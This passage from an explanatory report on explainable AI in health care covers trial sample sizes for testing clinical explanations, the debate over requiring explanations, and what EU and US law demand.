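Here p is the average death rate in the two groups, and d is the difference between them. The 16 comes from the fact that researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Meeting both conditions requires the true difference to be about 2.8 times its standard error. The squared standard error is 2p(1 − p) divided by the number of patients per group, so solving for that number gives a factor of 2 × 2.8², or roughly 16.

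For the explanation, p is 0.089 and d is 0.002, so each group needs about 325,000 patients. The table shows how quickly this number grows as the effect shrinks.

| Death rates compared | Difference | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (usual care) and 9% (prediction) | 1 point | 13,800 |
| 9% (prediction) and 8.5% (with explanation) | 0.5 points | 51,100 |
| 9% (prediction) and 8.8% (with explanation) | 0.2 points | about 325,000 |

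The trial would need 650,000 patients across its two groups, about six times as many as the Swedish mammography trial had. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (2026) found 31 randomised trials with about 1.69 million patients in total, so this trial alone would need more than a third as many. The median trial in the review by Han and colleagues had 359 patients.

Researchers could reduce the number of admissions needed by studying only the patients whom an explanation might affect. If the software shows explanations only with alerts, they can't directly help patients who never trigger one. Suppose that 10% of patients trigger an alert and 30% of those die. A fall of 0.2 points in mortality across all patients would then be a fall from 30% to 28% among patients with alerts. Detecting that takes about 8,200 patients with alerts in each group, or about 82,000 admissions per group.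 That is a quarter as many admissions as before and would be feasible for a large network of hospitals.

But a 2-point fall among those patients may be unrealistic. If prompt treatment lowers a patient's risk of death by 10 points, the explanation would have to lead doctors to promptly treat 20 more patients in every 100 than they would with the alert alone. None of the experiments with intensive-care doctors suggests that a list of factors has such a large effect on treatment.

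### Trials that hospitals could run

A trial can be much smaller if it measures what staff do instead of whether patients survive. Taj and colleagues describe a trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, in which a machine-learning alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist was associated with a shorter time to antibiotics (2.3 hours compared with 3.0). A similar trial could test the effect of an explanation by giving both groups the same alert and only one group the explanation.

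A better measure than speed alone is how often staff act on correct alerts and override false ones, because more persuasive alerts would also lead staff to give antibiotics to more patients who didn't need them. Stan and colleagues also want studies to record whether people accept and reject advice appropriately, along with the time and workload involved.

The same formula gives a rough size for such a trial. If staff override 50% of false alerts when they see the prediction alone, detecting a rise to 60% takes about 400 false alerts in each group. The trial should also check whether staff override more correct alerts. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 700 correct alerts in each group. If half of all alerts are false, 1,400 alerts per group would be enough for both.

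Someone still has to decide which alerts were correct. The final diagnosis may not show this, because a patient who received antibiotics early and recovered can look like someone who never had sepsis. Experts could review the records, provided they don't know which patients' doctors saw an explanation.

A trial can randomise individual patients or whole wards. CLOT randomised individual patients in a live hospital system, which is efficient. In a trial of explanations, though, the same doctor would see explanations for some patients and not others, and what she learned from them could affect how she treated both groups. Randomising whole wards reduces this problem, but it requires more patients because those on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. With 1,000 patients per ward, the trial needs twice as many patients even if differences between wards account for only 0.1% of the variation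 in deaths.

A compromise is for each ward's software to show explanations in some months and hide them in others, in random order, while the predictions and alert threshold stay the same. Each ward is then compared with itself, so lasting differences between wards matter much less. Doctors would still remember some of what they had learned from the explanations, but researchers could exclude data from the first week or two after each switch. The mammography trial used something similar on a smaller scale. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide whether to read mammograms from the AI group or the control group.

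Osmanodja and colleagues recommend testing the parts of a system separately and in combination. In the kidney clinic, this could mean randomly assigning some patients' doctors to receive alerts about high risks and, independently, some to see the contributing features. The trial would show whether the alerts help, whether the features help, and, with enough patients, whether the features help only when an alert has drawn attention to them. The software should also record how often doctors open each display. If the trial found no effect, researchers could then tell whether doctors had read the explanations and found them useless or had never seen them.

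Such trials should also record deaths, even though each would be too small to detect a modest effect. With 1,400 alerts per group, each for a different patient, and a death rate of 30%, a trial could reliably detect only changes of about 5 percentage points or more. Six trials using the same protocol would together include about 8,400 patients with alerts in each group, enough to detect the 2-point fall if clustering within wards were negligible.

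## Should clinical AI be required to explain its predictions?

The experiments with clinicians don't support requiring an explanation for every clinical prediction. Explanations have rarely made doctors more accurate or helped them catch a model's errors. They might help a developer find a fault or a patient challenge a decision, but researchers have seldom tested those uses. From August 2028, European law will require much of the AI in medical devices to be understandable to its users. US law exempts some advisory software from device regulation if clinicians can review the basis for its advice, but neither law requires evidence that an explanation works.

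### The case against a requirement

The best-known case against relying on explanations is *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), by Cinà, Röber and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help people understand how a model behaves in general, but not that they can justify a decision about one patient. Users often can't tell whether an explanation of a single case makes sense, so they fall back on intuition. Ghassemi and colleagues think that thorough validation, which tests how well the model performs on new patients, protects patients more directly.

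*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) objects to explanations that a second algorithm produces after a black box has made its prediction. They argue that because the black box still determines the prediction, the reader gains only a false impression of understanding it. They call this "ersatz understanding", as quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*. If they are right, requiring explanations could make matters worse by leading doctors to trust a model more than they should.

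Another argument against requiring explanations is that medicine already relies on treatments that doctors can't fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium steadies mood. They use both because the drugs help patients. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast along with the chest muscles and nearby lymph nodes, on the theory that taking more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that less drastic surgery worked as well. On this view, a regulator should check whether a model has proved accurate for a specific use and restrict it to that use, whether or not anyone can explain its predictions.

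Cinà and colleagues reply that a hospital can demand both validation and an explanation. They also think X-ray machines are a better comparison than drugs. Only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, and they have to know something about how it works because it can fail in ways they need to control. AI can also fail in unusual ways, for instance when the patients or the equipment change.

The reply is right that validation and explanation are compatible, but it doesn't show that an explanation gives a doctor the relevant kind of knowledge. A radiographer learns how the machine works and fails in general. Similar knowledge of an AI model would include which patients it was tested on and where it tends to be wrong, which a list of the factors behind one patient's prediction doesn't provide.

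Cinà and colleagues also argue that explanations of individual cases are more useful for health records than for images. A doctor can judge whether a high glucose level should matter, but a pixel means nothing by itself. The distinction is sensible, but being able to read each item isn't enough. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians could read every factor listed and still chose no better when the advice was wrong.

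The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Cinà and colleagues concede that explanation methods may not be mature enough for guidelines to require them. They suggest guidelines that allow such methods without prescribing one, and that ask developers to justify their choice.

### The case for a requirement

Some arguments for requiring explanations don't depend on whether they improve decisions. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* considers the question using four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. An explanation that changes no diagnosis does little to do good or avoid harm, but it could still respect a patient's autonomy or expose unfair treatment.

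Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, describe a problem for patient autonomy. If AI systems become more reliable than doctors, doctors will have a professional duty to follow them unless they have a good reason not to. But if nobody can understand how a system reached its conclusion, the doctor can't discuss the reasons with the patient. A woman deciding whether to have a breast removed may reasonably want to know why the system recommends it.

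But much of what she needs to know is how likely the cancer is to return, what the alternatives are, and how each would affect her life. The doctor can tell her most of this without knowing how the software weighed her scan. Ploug and Holm (2025) go further in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, arguing that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

Patients may also want to contest a decision. Suppose a hospital uses a risk score to choose patients for a specialist clinic, and turns a man down because his record wrongly lists him as a non-smoker. If he could see the model's inputs, he could have the mistake corrected. He wouldn't need to know how many points smoking contributes, so a plain list of the inputs might serve him as well as a SHAP chart. If his complaint were that the model underestimates risk for people like him, he would need its error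 rates for that group, and an explanation of his own score wouldn't include them.

Doctors who are accountable for a decision have good reason to want to know what it was based on, but an explanation can also make them look more in control than they were. If a hospital shows a heat map with every prediction and a doctor misses a cancer, the hospital might argue that the doctor had the means to spot the error, even though experiments have found that heat maps seldom help doctors do so. A record of what the doctor saw and decided, and of how well the model had performed in that hospital, would be more useful for deciding who was at fault.

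A more practical argument, noted by Cinà and colleagues, is that developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before starting clinical trials, which are slow and expensive. The asthma rule in the pneumonia models shows that inspecting a model can reveal a dangerous pattern. But a strange pattern can also be real and useful, and a model that relies on sensible factors can still predict badly. Developers would therefore do better to investigate an odd explanation than to reject the model because of it.

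Clinicians also say they want explanations. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* cites a survey of 40 computing and healthcare professionals in which only 27.5% received explanations from the AI systems they routinely used. It also cites an experiment in which radiologists were more accurate with heat maps than with a black-box system, although people who saw explanations overruled wrong outputs less often. Clinicians' wishes are a good reason to offer explanations, especially if doctors would otherwise ignore an accurate model, but a weaker reason to require them, since the sleep scorers who preferred explanations took about twice as long over their work.

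### Would simpler models settle the dispute?

Babic and colleagues object to after-the-fact explanations. Rudin's alternative, a model simple enough to read, would avoid that objection because the model would be its own explanation.

Cinà and colleagues agree with Rudin that interpretable models need not be less accurate. They cite a readable stroke model by Letham and colleagues that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods. Their other example of an accurate simple model predicts whether offenders will be re-arrested, so it provides little evidence about medicine.

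A less accurate model could be better for patients if doctors corrected more of its mistakes. Suppose a black box is wrong about 10 patients in every 100 and doctors correct 2 of those errors, leaving 8. A readable model that is wrong about 12 patients would also leave 8 errors if doctors corrected 4. To match the black box's result, doctors would have to catch a third of the readable model's errors, compared with a fifth of the black box's, without rejecting more correct predictions than they do with the black box.

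Few experiments with clinicians compare readable models with black boxes, because most compare the same model with and without an explanation. Without more direct comparisons, banning black boxes would risk giving up accuracy for a benefit that may not appear. A rule requiring developers to show that a readable model performs worse before they sell a black box would be easier to defend. This rule would sacrifice little where readable models perform as well, and it would still allow an image network that performs better.

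In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote treats opacity as a problem only to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the data it learned from, or to get the best decisions from the clinician and machine together. Grote compares three responses: explaining black-box models, building interpretable models, and reliabilism, which bases trust in a model on its record of being right. It is useful to judge these responses against each goal separately, because the best response for one may not be the best for the other. For example, testing a model in five more hospitals shows fairly directly whether it works elsewhere, but not whether doctors there use it well.

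### Different purposes need different tests

An explanation that doesn't help clinicians may still help other people. Doshi-Velez and Kim say the evaluation should match the claim, so a study would have to show that benefit with those people doing their own task.

| User | Purpose | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Make better decisions | Compare decisions with the prediction alone and with an explanation added |
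| Developer | Find faults before release | Plant known faults in some models and count how many developers find with and without explanations |
| Auditor | Detect use of a forbidden factor, such as insurance status | Mix models that use the factor with models that don't, and see whether auditors can tell them apart |
| Patient | Understand or challenge a decision | Include decisions based on wrong facts, and record whether patients notice and object to the right ones |

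Each test needs a comparison group without explanations. For example, an auditor could check whether a model uses insurance status by changing that value in a thousand records and seeing whether the predictions change. If this works as well as reading a thousand SHAP charts, the charts add nothing to the audit.

The purposes can also conflict. An auditor needs a faithful explanation above all, even if it is long and strange, while a busy doctor may prefer to see three familiar factors. Developers who tidy up an explanation for the doctor, as the insulin researchers did, can hide a fault that the auditor needs to see. Separate explanations for doctors and auditors would therefore be safer.

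Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found little research on patients, and many studies leave out clinicians too. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* cites a review of 213 cardiac studies. Almost half of those studies did not evaluate their explanations, and only 11% relied on feedback from healthcare professionals.

### Does the need fade with experience?

Clinicians might need explanations only while they are getting used to a tool. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care, and concludes that explanations matter most for establishing initial trust. As clinicians see the predictions come true, they rely on their own experience of the tool instead.

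The 14 clinicians looked at a prototype that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For each of two patients, it listed the three main factors according to each of two explanation methods. For the first patient, one method's top factor was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, while the other method's list left it out. The clinicians were not very worried by such disagreements as long as the prediction was right. Six said that accurate predictions mattered more to their trust than accurate explanations.

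This is only weak evidence that the need fades. Rahman interviewed each person once, and none had used an AI-driven decision tool at work, so they were guessing how they would feel after months of use. Eleven mentioned repeated exposure or consistent performance as a source of trust, but only two said the need for explanations depended on a clinician's experience. Both predictions in the exercise were also correct. Clinicians might care more about a strange explanation if they knew the alert could be false.

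Even if the need for explanations fades, a hospital might not want clinicians to stop reading them. After 200 correct alerts, a doctor may reasonably stop checking the reasons and then accept a false alert. A hospital could study this by making explanations optional and recording for a year how often staff open them and how often they reject false alerts. If staff stopped opening the explanations but rejected as many false alerts as before, the hospital could safely remove them.

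### What European law requires

The European AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and known risks. They must describe features that help to explain the output only where applicable, so the article does not require every system to produce a SHAP chart or a heat map. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it.

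Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation that made the decision to explain the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. The right covers only the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which in health care include emergency patient triage and deciding who is eligible for public health services. Article 86 doesn't cover most diagnostic software, because that software is high-risk by a different route, as a medical device that needs an outside body's assessment.

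The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not amend the right to an explanation in Article 86, which has formally applied since August 2026. But that right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, so patients probably can't use it until the classification rules apply.

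| | Medical devices | Listed uses, such as emergency triage |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and human oversight | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| Right to an explanation | Not covered, unless the device also has a listed use | Probably usable from 2 December 2027 |

A system on the market before the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. Many patients' care could therefore involve older, exempt software for years.

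The duties may also be reduced before they apply to medical devices. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where other product laws already give equal or better protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements there, including those on transparency and oversight. Separately, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the rules for medical devices and the Act's list of product laws. The 2026 regulation has already moved machinery to a part of that list where most of the Act no longer applies directly. If medical devices were moved there too, Articles 13 and 14 would affect them only through any corresponding requirements added to the device rules.

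None of these provisions requires a manufacturer to show that an explanation improves decisions. Testing a system with doctors would be a natural way to show that they can interpret its output correctly, but the Act does not require such a test. Technical standards could fill the gap. However, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by that update, and it covers developers' quality management.

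Under the 2026 regulation, providers and users of AI must also support their staff's understanding of the technology, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding, so a hospital could comply without checking whether its nurses can read a heat map.

### What US law requires

The United States has no general rule requiring clinical AI to explain its predictions. Explanations matter mainly because they can affect whether software counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians falls outside the Food and Drug Administration's device rules if it meets several conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. A program that finds tumours on X-rays is therefore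 still a device, even if it explains its predictions well.

The basis for a recommendation includes more than the factors that contributed to it. In 2022 guidance, the agency recommended that developers describe in plain language the intended patients, the inputs, the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. This is closer to what critics of explanations want doctors to know, because it includes evidence of whether the software works. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026, but only Congress can change the condition about independent review.

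The condition concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do. A developer does not have to show by experiment that doctors actually review the basis, or that they reject bad advice when they do. For software that does count as a device, the agency can ask for studies of how people use the whole product, but it has no general requirement to compare the same prediction with and without an explanation. The usefulness criterion proposed by Lago and colleagues, who are researchers at the agency, would measure an explanation's effect on users, but it is not a rule.
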